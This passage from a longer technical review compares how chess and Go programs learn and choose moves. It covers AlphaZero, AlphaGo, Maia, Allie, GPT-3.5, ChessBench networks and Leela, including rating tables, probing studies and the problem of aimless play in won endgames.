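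Other reinforcement learning methods often measure the divergence in the opposite direction, as KL(y, P), which makes the probabilities proportional to P × exp(Q/λ). The probability of weaker moves then falls faster. With the same λ after 800 visits, C would get more than 98%, compared with 87% under AlphaZero's rule.

Grill and colleagues also tested replacing visit shares with the exact solution in a scaled-down version of MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that searches with a learned model of its environment. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the change helped greatly with 5 simulations per move and only slightly with 50. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from using the exact solution as the training target. With so few simulations, visit shares are coarse, and a promising move may not receive any visits. The experiments covered Atari games and simulated robot control, so they do not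 show how much the change would help in chess.

The result implies that AlphaZero starts with the network's prediction of which move its own search would choose, then shifts toward moves with better estimated results. It stays close to the prediction when it runs few simulations and relies more on the estimated results as it runs more.

### From human games to self-play

AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo relied more on human play. Silver and colleagues trained it first to predict expert moves and then by reward, just as language models are pretrained before reinforcement learning. The first network predicted expert moves with 57% accuracy, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier work.

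Small gains in accuracy made networks that predicted human moves much stronger. One with 55.9% accuracy won 67% of its games against one with 55.4% when both chose moves without searching. When AlphaGo used a network in its search, speed mattered too. The most accurate version averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds instead of 5. It won 69% of its games without search but only 5% with search.

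Training the network to imitate human moves took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors, and the reward training took one more day. The resulting network, choosing each move without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi, but it was also worse at predicting human moves. The reward-trained network also won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network it started from, which is a fairer measure of what the reward training added.

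The finished AlphaGo took its move suggestions from the imitating network, but it learned its values from games played by the reward-trained one. The team first trained the value network on complete human games, but it memorised their results, with an average squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the reward-trained network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. The errors were then 0.226 and 0.234, so the network did almost as well on new positions as on those it had trained on. Values learned from the reward-trained player also worked better in AlphaGo than values learned from the imitating one.

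AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and trained without human games. DeepMind's Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with 1,600 simulations for each move. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

Silver and colleagues also compared learning from people with learning from self-play. They trained one network on human games and tested it, along with AlphaGo Zero's networks, on games between professionals:

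| Network | Professional moves predicted | Squared error on game results |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was the best at predicting professionals' moves. But AlphaGo Zero, in its three-day training run, became the stronger player within 24 hours when each network guided a search. According to the table, AlphaGo Zero was also better at predicting who won the professionals' games, although a sentence in the author manuscript states the opposite.

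This is good evidence that predicting strong players' moves and playing well are different skills, and cleaner evidence than Deep Thought's tuning, since the first two networks had the same design. But it does not isolate the effect of the training signal, because AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games, while the collection of human games used for AlphaGo held 160,000. The team also gave the value term only a hundredth of its usual weight when training on human games, to stop the network from memorising results.

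In a second experiment, the team trained several network designs on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Combining the policy and the value in one network made its predictions of professional moves slightly less accurate, but it also reduced the error in its values and made the program about 600 Elo points stronger.

The larger AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, playing the move its network gave the highest probability, it reached 3,055. This is close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion with a search running on 176 graphics processors. A single network evaluation now provided much of what the program had found by searching, but search still added more than 2,000 points.

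### Strength from each output alone

In the 2024 chess tournament that gave AlphaZero its three ratings, Ruoss and colleagues also entered Leela Chess Zero in the same three forms. They gave each form 10,000 puzzles as well, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right:

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% |
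| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

In both engines, the value output chose better moves than the policy output. The gap was 215 rating points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela, well beyond each rating's margin of error of 16 to 25 points. Search added another 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela, more than the gain from using the value output instead of the policy.

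Leela's policy alone beat AlphaZero's value alone by 300 points, so a player using well-trained move probabilities can beat one using a weaker evaluator. The tournament does not show why Leela's outputs were better. Ruoss and colleagues used a large convolutional network for Leela, not one of its newer transformers, and the network's developers had not published its training data or exact design. Ruoss and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from comparisons between engines trained so differently.

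A value-only player also uses more computation per move, because it evaluates the position after every legal move. With about 30 legal moves, that takes about 30 network evaluations, while a policy-only player needs just one, of the current position. Part of the value-only player's lead may come from evaluating the positions its moves lead to, rather than from values being easier to learn or more accurate.

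AlphaGo's developers had tested its parts in a similar way, though their value-only version did use a search:

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone, without search | 1517 |
| Search with the value network and simple move suggestions | 1655 |
| Search with the policy and value networks | 2177 |
| Search with both networks and quick games played to the end | 2890 |

A search that already had the value network gained 522 points when the policy network's move suggestions replaced the simple ones. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so a search that spreads its visits too widely cannot look far ahead, however good its values are.

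## Maia, Allie and GPT-3.5 as predictors of the move a person would play

The move probabilities in AlphaZero's network predict which move its own search will choose. Maia uses the same kind of network but learns from people's games, so its probabilities predict which move a person will choose. To build it, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, adapted Leela Chess Zero's network, trained it on games from Lichess instead of self-play games, and left out the search. Maia takes a position and the 12 half-moves that led to it as input, and plays the move its network rates most probable.

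The team trained nine networks, one for each 100-point band of Lichess ratings from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. They tested every network on new games from all nine bands, using about 500,000 positions per band. They excluded games with a minute or less per player, each side's first five moves (which many players know by heart), and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. They measured *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the network's top prediction matched the move the person played.

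Each network was most accurate at predicting the moves of players rated at or slightly above the rating band it was trained on. The highest accuracy was 50.8% for the 1100 network and 52.9% for the 1900 network. The worst pairing, the 1900 network predicting players rated 1100, was still right 46% of the time.

No predictor can get close to 100% accuracy, because people with the same rating choose different moves in the same position. In the invented position with moves A, B and C, a predictor given the experts' exact move frequencies would be right only 60% of the time.

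### Why engines match people less well

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave the same test to 15 versions of Stockfish, each with a different limit on its search depth, and to eight versions of Leela from different stages of its training:

| Program | Best accuracy | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, 1100 network | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, 1900 network | 52.9% | 1900 |
| Leela, early in training | 26.3% | 1100 |
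| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |

An engine's choice usually matches a person's when the best move is also the popular one, as when a player has to recapture a piece, but not when people tend to go wrong. Weakening the engine doesn't fix this, because a shallow search leads to different mistakes from the ones people make. Even at depth 1, Stockfish matched the moves of players rated 1900 better than those of players rated 1100. The project's website, Maia Chess, describes the weakened engine's play as regular Stockfish chess "with a lot of noise mixed in".

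Maia predicted both good moves and blunders more accurately than Leela, although good moves were easier for every program to predict. Adding a search of only ten simulations lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. This drop is to be expected, since search moves the choice away from the network's prediction.

### Later predictors

Maia-2 (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single network that takes the players' ratings as input. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories and learns a list of numbers for each, which the network combines with the position.

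*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) introduced Allie, a model that treats a chess game like text. Each of the 1,968 possible moves is a token, and tokens for the two players' ratings and the time limit come first. Each rating token is a mixture of a "weak" token for 500 and a "strong" token for 3000, so 1750 is an equal mix of the two. The researchers started from the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it on 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes. Besides the next move, Allie predicts how long a person would think and who will win.

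Maia-3 came in 2026. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained it on more recent blitz games, sampled so that all skill levels counted equally. They compared it with earlier models on Allie's test set of 884,049 positions, which has the same exclusions as Maia's:

| Model | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
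| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Maia-3 has 79 million parameters (weights) and Allie has 355 million, so the gain did not come from size. Part of it came from giving the network the seven previous positions as well as the current one, which raised accuracy substantially. Earlier moves help a predictor because people follow plans and repeat habits, but they are of little use to an evaluator because, apart from rules such as repetition, they don't change which move is best.

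The clock is another such clue, but Maia-3 doesn't take it as an input, and its training data leaves out the rest of a game once a player first drops below 30 seconds. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports a model of the same size that does use the clock. It beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points in severe time trouble. Shuffling its time inputs erased 4.3 points of the lead in severe time trouble, so most of that lead came from the timing information.

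*Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, October 2026) compared Maia-3 with Allie 2.0, a much larger successor to Allie, and with Chessbook-1. Marcus built Chessbook-1 and chose the tests. All the positions came from Lichess games played in September 2026, after each model's training data ended. On 28,000 blitz positions, spread evenly over seven rating bands, Allie 2.0 predicted 57.5% of the players' moves and the other two predicted 57.3% each, a difference within the margin of error. On 30,000 positions from games at every speed, Allie 2.0 led by about a percentage point in most rating bands. Allie 2.0 has 5.6 billion parameters, 28 times as many as Chessbook-1.

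The three models differed more in how well their playing strength matched the rating they were set to. Marcus graded this match at 81 out of 100 for Chessbook-1, 56 for Maia-3 and 48 for Allie 2.0. By this account, Maia-3 plays too well at low ratings, while Allie 2.0's strength drifts at both ends of the scale. Chessbook-1's developer designed the grades, so they deserve less weight than the accuracy figures, which did not favour Chessbook-1. Predicting moves and matching a rating are different tasks, so Allie 2.0 could be the best predictor and still get the lowest grade for strength.

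### How an accurate predictor can play at the wrong strength

Move-matching accuracy depends only on the move a model predicts as most likely. A program that samples its moves from the predicted probabilities will sometimes play unlikely ones, and a few of those can decide a game. Marcus gives the example of a model that assigns 95% probability to the right move and 5% to strange blunders. If it samples 40 moves, it will blunder twice on average.

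The error can be much harder to see than that. Suppose players at some level blunder on 2% of their moves, and a model assigns blunders a 5% probability but is otherwise perfect. Its most likely move is still the same as a perfect model's in almost every position, so its accuracy hardly changes. But if its moves are sampled from its probabilities, it blunders an average of twice in 40 moves, compared with 0.8 times for the players.

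Marcus also reports the average probability that each model gave to the move the person played, which was 27.9% for Allie 2.0 and 27.6% for Maia-3. Raising the blunder rate from 2% to 5% would lower an average of 27.9% to about 27.6%, because the average is a geometric mean and blunders are rare. An error that more than doubles the blunder rate would therefore change the average by only about as much as the gap between these two models, which are practically tied.

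A program that always picks the most likely move has the opposite problem. If each player in a group blunders now and then, but in different positions, a blunder is rarely the most common move in any position. The program therefore leaves these errors out and plays better than the people it learned from. Sampling moves according to the model's probabilities restores the errors, at the right rate if those probabilities are accurate.

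### Outplaying the players in the training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), a different team from Allie's, studied this effect directly in *Transcendence*. They call it transcendence when a model trained only to imitate a group of players outperforms the best of them.

Their argument starts with sampling. If *k* players contribute equally to the data in every position, a perfect imitator that samples its moves has an expected result of

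R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

where R₁ to R_k are the players' own expected results. An average can't exceed its largest member, so this model can't beat the best player.

Taking the most likely move works like a majority vote. For example, three players might face three equally common kinds of position, with each player misplaying a different kind and playing the other two correctly. Each player is then right two thirds of the time, and so is a model that samples from their moves. But two of the three players choose the right move in every position, so a model that takes the most likely move is always right. If all three players misplay the same kind in the same way, this model repeats their mistake.

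A setting called *temperature*, T, covers the range between these two rules. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and 0.5 turns them into about 78%, 20% and 2%. At 0.001, the program almost always plays the most likely move.

To test the idea, the team trained models with 50 million parameters on written records of Lichess games, one character at a time, without providing the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a level of about 1500, but the third did not play better than the players it was trained on.

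These ratings come from 300 games per model against three levels of Stockfish, whose ratings had margins of error of about 45 to 60 points. The first model's lead over its players is several hundred points, far more than those margins could explain.

Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. In 100 games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This is consistent with the main benefit being the avoidance of occasional blunders.

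Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data was less varied. They argue that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same comparison doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. The variety of moves did fall as the rating cap rose, but they could measure it only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middlegame. Three models are also too few to confirm the explanation. The proof assumes that every player could face every position, but most positions after the opening occur only once. The researchers add that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

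### Allie's search

Allie's developers had to match players from beginners to grandmasters. They tested four versions of Allie on Lichess, as part of a study of 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. The first column of figures in this table is the average gap between a version's strength and its opponents' ratings. The other two give its estimated strength against weak and strong players:

| Version of Allie | Average gap | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 |
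|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest move, rating set to 2500 | 328 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Sampled move, rating set to the opponent's | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| The same, with a search of fixed length | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| The same, with a search of varying length | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

Sampling worked well against weak players but badly against strong ones. Taking the most likely move made Allie far too strong for weak players, but Allie still lost 75% of its games against players rated above 2400, so removing individual errors was evidently not enough at that level. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues observed that the versions without search lost pieces in ways that strong players don't. A strong player usually checks the opponent's replies before moving, and a single pass through the network can miss what that check would find.

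Search needs some way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, so Allie also estimates value. It learned this from the results of human games, without using an engine. Its estimates predicted results about as well as Stockfish's did after Stockfish had examined a million positions, and sometimes better, perhaps because Allie, unlike Stockfish, is given the players' ratings.

Allie's search follows AlphaZero's, but its length varies. Allie predicts how long a person would think, multiplies that time by a constant, and runs that many simulations. The constant is set to give an average of 50 simulations, the same as in the fixed version. Running more simulations where people would think longer raised Allie's strength against 2500-rated players from 2318 to 2528.

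The search added nearly 400 points against these players but raised overall accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Two programs can therefore predict people's moves almost equally well and still differ greatly in strength. The accuracy figure is an average over all ratings, and from about 2300 upwards the searching version predicted moves slightly better. Search had made Maia's predictions worse, but it did not do the same to Allie's. The reason is unclear because both the networks and the searches differed.

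Like AlphaGo, Allie with search combines a predictor of human moves with value estimates, but it never trained by playing games and receiving a reward.

### GPT-3.5 and the record of a game

Maia and Allie learned from chess games, though Allie started from GPT-2. In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model for writing English text, and users soon discovered that it could play chess. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave it a game's moves so far in standard notation, under a header naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, and used its continuation of the text as its next move. The model was given no picture of the board, but it played no illegal moves in at least a few thousand.

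Ruoss and colleagues later measured GPT-3.5's Lichess rating against bots at 1755, compared with 2224 for Leela's move probabilities alone. GPT-3.5 solved 66.5% of their 10,000 puzzles, about ten percentage points more than AlphaZero's move probabilities alone. It may have been trained on far more chess than Allie, and it had also been trained to follow instructions, so it was not purely a product of pretraining. As far as Allie's developers knew, nobody had trained it specifically to play chess.

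Carlini showed that the model was continuing a game record rather than choosing moves to win. In the Bongcloud, a joke opening, White moves the king forward on the second move, which is a terrible move. The model replied by moving Black's king forward too, which a move evaluator would not have chosen because it is one of the worst replies available. Carlini's explanation is that people who face the Bongcloud are usually not playing seriously and often copy the move as a joke, as Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura once did.

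In another test, Carlini took chess puzzles and replaced the moves that led to each position with a legal but absurd sequence that reached the same position. The model then did only half as well. Carlini suggested that the strange moves may have made the text look like a game between weak players, so that the model predicted weak moves, or that they may have caused the model to track the pieces' positions incorrectly.

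GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct now belongs to history: on chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, several general-purpose models from 2026 rank above Maia's 1900 network.

### The board and the players' skill inside a model

OpenAI did not release the model's weights, so outsiders could not examine its internals to decide between Carlini's explanations. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small models of the same general kind to predict the records of 16 million Lichess games one character at a time, without being given the rules. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's lowest level, which is rated roughly 1300. By the tenth turn, each of the 100 games Karvonen checked differed from every game in the training data, so the model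 was not reciting games.

Karvonen used *linear probes* to test whether the model represents the board internally. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers to predict a fact, in this case what stands on a given square. The probes were right for 99.6% of squares in new games, compared with 74.7% when Karvonen applied the same method to an untrained network.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Karvonen erased a piece from the model's internal board. He chose a piece the model was about to move and subtracted its pattern from the network's internal numbers, leaving the text of the game unchanged. The edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%. It also blurred the model's representation of some other pieces, which may explain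 part of the remaining 8%.

The model also represented the players' skill. A probe could distinguish games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. The model was given no ratings and was trained only to predict the next move, but it learned to estimate skill because skill helps with that prediction.

Karvonen then changed the estimate. He averaged the network's internal numbers over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak ones, and took the difference as a "skill vector". Adding it to the network should make the model predict stronger players, and subtracting it weaker ones. The larger model's scores against Stockfish's lowest level were:

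| Start of the game | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

From the normal starting position, adding skill helped only a little. Karvonen suggests that the model was already predicting the moves of players stronger than itself, since the average rating in its data was 1690. When games began with 20 random moves, the same change multiplied its score by 2.6. The probe classified 99.4% of these random openings as played by weak players.

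This supports Carlini's first explanation, though in a far smaller model than GPT-3.5. The random moves had lowered the model's estimate of the players' skill, and it predicted poor moves although it could have predicted better ones. The second explanation may still account for some of the drop in score, because the skill vector did not fully restore it. Random moves can also leave the model in a bad position, which a higher estimate of skill would not fix.

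Maia-3 and Allie make this adjustment explicitly, through the ratings in their input. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) found that a higher rating brings later layers of Maia-3's network into use. The paper compares this with evidence that human players plan further ahead as they improve.

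## ChessBench, one network design trained on values and on moves

Maia learned from human games and AlphaZero from its own, so differences in their play could come from their training data as well as their methods. Ruoss and colleagues removed the difference in data by using one engine, Stockfish 16, to label positions with both values and moves. They then trained the same network design on each kind of label. Each network learned to reproduce Stockfish's labels, and none played games or received a reward during training.

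The team built the ChessBench dataset from 10 million games people played on Lichess in February 2023. Removing duplicates left about 530 million positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the value of each position and another 50 milliseconds on each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion action-values, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The team converted the scores to winning percentages with the Lichess formula and counted every forced checkmate as 100%.

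### Three targets and their picking rules

The networks are transformers, the design behind most language models, and they read a position as a line of 77 characters. The team trained them on three targets, each with its own rule for choosing a move:

- Action-value: the network reads a position and one legal move, and learns the percentage that Stockfish gave that move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest result.
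- State-value: the network reads only a position and learns its percentage for the side to move. To play, the program runs the network on the position after each legal move and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off.
- Best move: the network reads a position and learns which move had the highest action-value. To play, the program runs the network once and picks the most probable move. This is behavioural cloning with an engine as the teacher.

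The value networks divide the range of possible values, from 0% to 100%, into equal bins, 128 of them in the largest networks, and give each bin a probability. The program then takes the average over the bins, weighted by probability. If two moves both most likely lead to a draw but one has better winning chances, the average separates them, while the most likely bin would be the same for both. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tried both methods on a later DeepMind network in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. The network reached a rating of 2923 with the average and 2875 with the most likely bin.

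### The largest network

For the full dataset, Ruoss and colleagues used only the action-value target, with networks of three sizes:

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with a search of 400 simulations. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. But the networks were weaker in positions unlike those of ordinary chess. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, the smallest network's Lichess rating against bots fell from 2054 to 1539.

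The largest network was rated 2895 on Lichess after 174 blitz games against people, and 2299 after 228 games played mostly against bots. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap. People resign lost games, while bots play on. People and bots rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots punish more reliably. Strong players who reviewed its games described its style as aggressive, with many sacrifices, and traced most of its losses against bots to one tactical blunder per game.

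Ruoss and colleagues describe a rating of 2895 as grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids that label for searchless networks because it rests on online blitz and engine ratings, and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls.

### Values against moves

To compare the targets, the team trained networks with 9 million parameters on 1 million games. They then repeated the comparison with 40 million labels for each network, because a position has one value and one best move but about 29 action-values. The last two columns give each network's Elo lead over the one that imitated Stockfish's moves:

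| Target | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's best move chosen | Lead, same number of games | Lead, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | 83.3% | 63.0% | 492 | 252 |
| State-value | 77.5% | 58.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

With equal numbers of labels, the two value networks were about equally strong, so the action-value network had led mainly because it had more labels. The imitating network stayed about 250 points behind either way.

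The imitating network was also the worst of the three at choosing Stockfish's best move, the one task it was trained on. All three networks had the same teacher, so the result can't be explained by a weaker teacher, which may be why the Go network trained on human games lost to AlphaGo Zero. The imitating network arguably had the most careful labels, because finding each best move meant comparing about 30 evaluations, or roughly 1.5 seconds of Stockfish's time, while each state-value came from a single 50-millisecond evaluation.

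Although the programs were trained on equal numbers of labels, the two value-based ones use more computation during play. Like the value-only versions of AlphaZero and Leela, they run their networks about 30 times per move, while the imitating program runs its network once. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts both value-based players as searching to depth one. Some of the 250 points may come from this extra computation, but the experiment cannot show how many.

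The value-based programs also need to be given the legal moves. The action-value network was not trained on illegal moves, so its scores for them are meaningless. When the team used it to score all 1,968 moves in the notation, the highest-scoring move was legal in only 0.5% of test positions. The imitating network's top prediction was legal in 99.5% of them, because every move it was trained to predict was legal.

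### How much information a label carries

Ruoss and colleagues offer a different explanation for the imitating network's weakness, which is that a best-move label leaves out Stockfish's evaluations of the other moves. In the invented position with expected results of 0.45 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.70 for C, the action-value labels are those three numbers, and the best-move label is just "C". The best-move label would still be "C" if B were worth 0.69 or lost at once.

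The training loss also doesn't depend on how good the other moves are. When the best-move label is C, the loss is −log P(C), so a network that gives C a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, whether the other 50% goes to a move that is nearly as good or to a blunder. When several moves tied for best, the team picked one arbitrarily as the label, and giving probability to another of them raised the loss as much as giving it to a blunder.

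One of the team's measurements fits this explanation. They compared each network's ranking of all the legal moves with Stockfish's, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The action-value network scored 0.259, the state-value network 0.215 and the imitating network 0.116. The imitating network chose the best move nearly as often as the state-value network but ranked the other moves much less accurately, which matters whenever it misses the best move.

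If this explanation is right, a predictor should be much stronger when trained on a probability for every move instead of only the best move. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that such training "would largely close this gap", but they did not try it.

*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) used the ChessBench data to compare two ways of labelling an action-value. One marks a single bin as correct and all others as equally wrong. The other spreads the label over about six neighbouring bins, so that a near miss is penalised less than a large error. With single-bin labels, the largest network beat AlphaZero on puzzles only when AlphaZero played without search. With spread labels, it nearly matched AlphaZero with search. The effect was smaller in Ruoss and colleagues' small network, which solved 82.0% of puzzles with spread labels and 80.6% with single-bin labels.

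Leela's networks come closer to testing the idea on moves. Leela's policy, like AlphaZero's, learns from visit shares, so its label covers several moves (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) adds a second target, the same shares softened at a temperature of 4. If the search gave A, B and C 8%, 5% and 87% of its visits, the softened target is about 27%, 24% and 49%, which gives the order of the weaker moves more weight in training.

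Monroe and colleagues entered a Leela network of this kind, with 191 million parameters, in a tournament with the ChessBench networks. Playing its most probable move, it reached a rating of 2374, compared with 2299 for the largest ChessBench network choosing by action-values. The margins of error are about 36 points each, so the lead is uncertain, but the result shows that a predictor trained on full distributions can be as strong as a good searchless evaluator. The Leela network also used about a fiftieth of the computation per move. The tournament doesn't isolate the effect of the label, though, because the Leela network also had a different teacher, different training games and a design made specially for chess.

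Comparing the two methods within each Leela network avoids some of these problems. When the same network chose moves by its values instead of its move predictions, it reached 2466, a gain of 92 points. An older Leela network gained 72. Both gaps are much smaller than the 250 points between the ChessBench targets, as expected if the explanation is right. But Leela's values come from game results, which are noisier than Stockfish's estimates, so weaker values may also have narrowed the gaps.

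### The same targets with less data

Ye and colleagues trained networks of about 7 million parameters on the three ChessBench targets, using far fewer games. They also trained a model of their own, called DiffuSearch, which predicts Stockfish's next four moves and the positions between them. These are the ratings from their tournament, which are not comparable with the ones above:

| Target | 10,000 games | 100,000 games |
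|---|---|---|
| Action-value | 1294 | 1521 |
| State-value | 1028 | 1078 |
| Best move | 1075 | 1467 |
| Next four moves and the positions between them (DiffuSearch) | 1728 | 1995 |

Here the imitating network beat the state-value network, by 47 points with the smaller dataset and 389 with the larger one. With 100,000 games, it also came within 54 points of the action-value network, which had 29 times as many labels. This contradicts the order that Ruoss and colleagues found, so the advantage of values over moves evidently depends on more than the choice of target. The cause of the difference is unclear. Ruoss and colleagues gave each network at least 40 million labels, while the largest state-value set here had 6.6 million. But the imitating network's lead grew as the data increased, so a shortage of data could explain the difference only if that trend reversed with still more data. The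 two teams also differed in network details and training.

DiffuSearch still learns one best move per position, so it doesn't test the full distribution of moves either. It adds information about what happens after that move. The model starts with blanks for all the moves and positions it has to predict, fills them in, and revises its lowest-confidence predictions over 20 passes.

With 10,000 games, predicting later moves and positions raised the share of positions in which the model chose Stockfish's move from 22.1% to 41.3%. To find out why, Ye and colleagues replaced the later moves in the training data with random ones but kept the positions that those moves led to. The share was still 39.5%. When the later positions were random too, it fell to 22.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how moves change the board rather than from seeing good play. The training method also mattered,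 since an ordinary transformer that learned the same sequences from left to right reached only 27.4%. Part of DiffuSearch's strength may also come from its 20 passes, and part of the value-based players' strength may come from their 30 evaluations.

### Indecisiveness in won positions

When Ruoss and colleagues' program chose moves by expected result, it sometimes played aimlessly while winning easily, a problem they call indecisiveness. Stockfish reports a forced mate as a number of moves, but the training labels record every forced mate as 100%. With 128 bins, the top bin starts at about 99.2%, so by the Lichess formula it also includes any advantage of more than about 13 pawns. The network learns to give all such moves nearly the same value.

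In one game, the smallest network had White against a person with a blitz rating of 2145. A knight check on h6 would have forced mate in three, and a knight check on d6 forced mate in five. Both moves belonged in the top bin, and the program played the slower one. It would still win by carrying out the mate in five, but the network receives only the current position and has no record of a plan, so on the next move it may start on a different one. A longer game gives the program more chances to blunder, and a won game can end in a draw or a loss.

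The team worked around this by using Stockfish, which, unlike the program, searches, to choose moves in clearly won positions. If the program's top five moves all score above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agrees, the program plays whichever of them Stockfish rates highest. Because the network can't detect repetitions, the program also resets the value of any move that would allow a draw by threefold repetition to 50%.

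Even with more accurate values, a program that only maximises the expected result would be indifferent between mate in three and mate in five, because both have an expected result of 1. McGoldrick's idealised engine would be indifferent too, but it would still win eventually if its values took account of the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. As the limit approached, moves that wasted time would stop being winning moves. A program with imperfect estimates is not guaranteed to win.

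Leela's users have described something very similar. In the forum discussion *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, OliverBr reported that Leela gave away pieces for nothing in winning endgames, then played well and won once the fifty-move rule became a threat. In the same discussion, MOBMAT pointed to the difference between finding any winning line and finding the shortest. These are anecdotes about an old version, but they are what one would expect from a strong program that values all wins equally.

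Leela's developers gave its network a "moves left" output, which predicts how many half-moves remain in the game. Because this prediction is separate from the estimate of the result, the search can use it mainly to choose between moves that are about equally good, for example by preferring the shorter of two wins.

Another remedy is to make the value itself favour faster wins. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a small system modelled on AlphaZero whose search multiplies values by 0.99 for every half-move. Mate in three takes five half-moves and mate in five takes nine, so on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1 they are worth about 0.95 and 0.91, and the program picks the faster mate. It also delays losing as long as it can, because a later loss has a less negative value.

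A drawback of the discount is that the value depends on how soon the game ends as well as on the expected result. A certain win 40 half-moves away is worth 0.67. A line that ends after five half-moves, with a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing, is worth 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so the program would choose the riskier line. Braun introduced discounting because many training games were running close to the limit of 250 half-moves. The program got better at finishing won games after several changes were made together, so nobody knows how much the discount contributed.

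Schultz and colleagues solved the problem by training their network, which lists the legal moves with a value for each, to also predict the move Stockfish had chosen. The network can then finish won games without consulting Stockfish, because it can use this prediction when its own values don't separate the moves. The aimless moves came back when the team trained a version to write out a search before choosing, because the training examples did not include the quickest wins. For those tests, the researchers stopped each game once one side was ahead by the equivalent of 12 pawns.

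## Leela's Chessformer before and after training on wins

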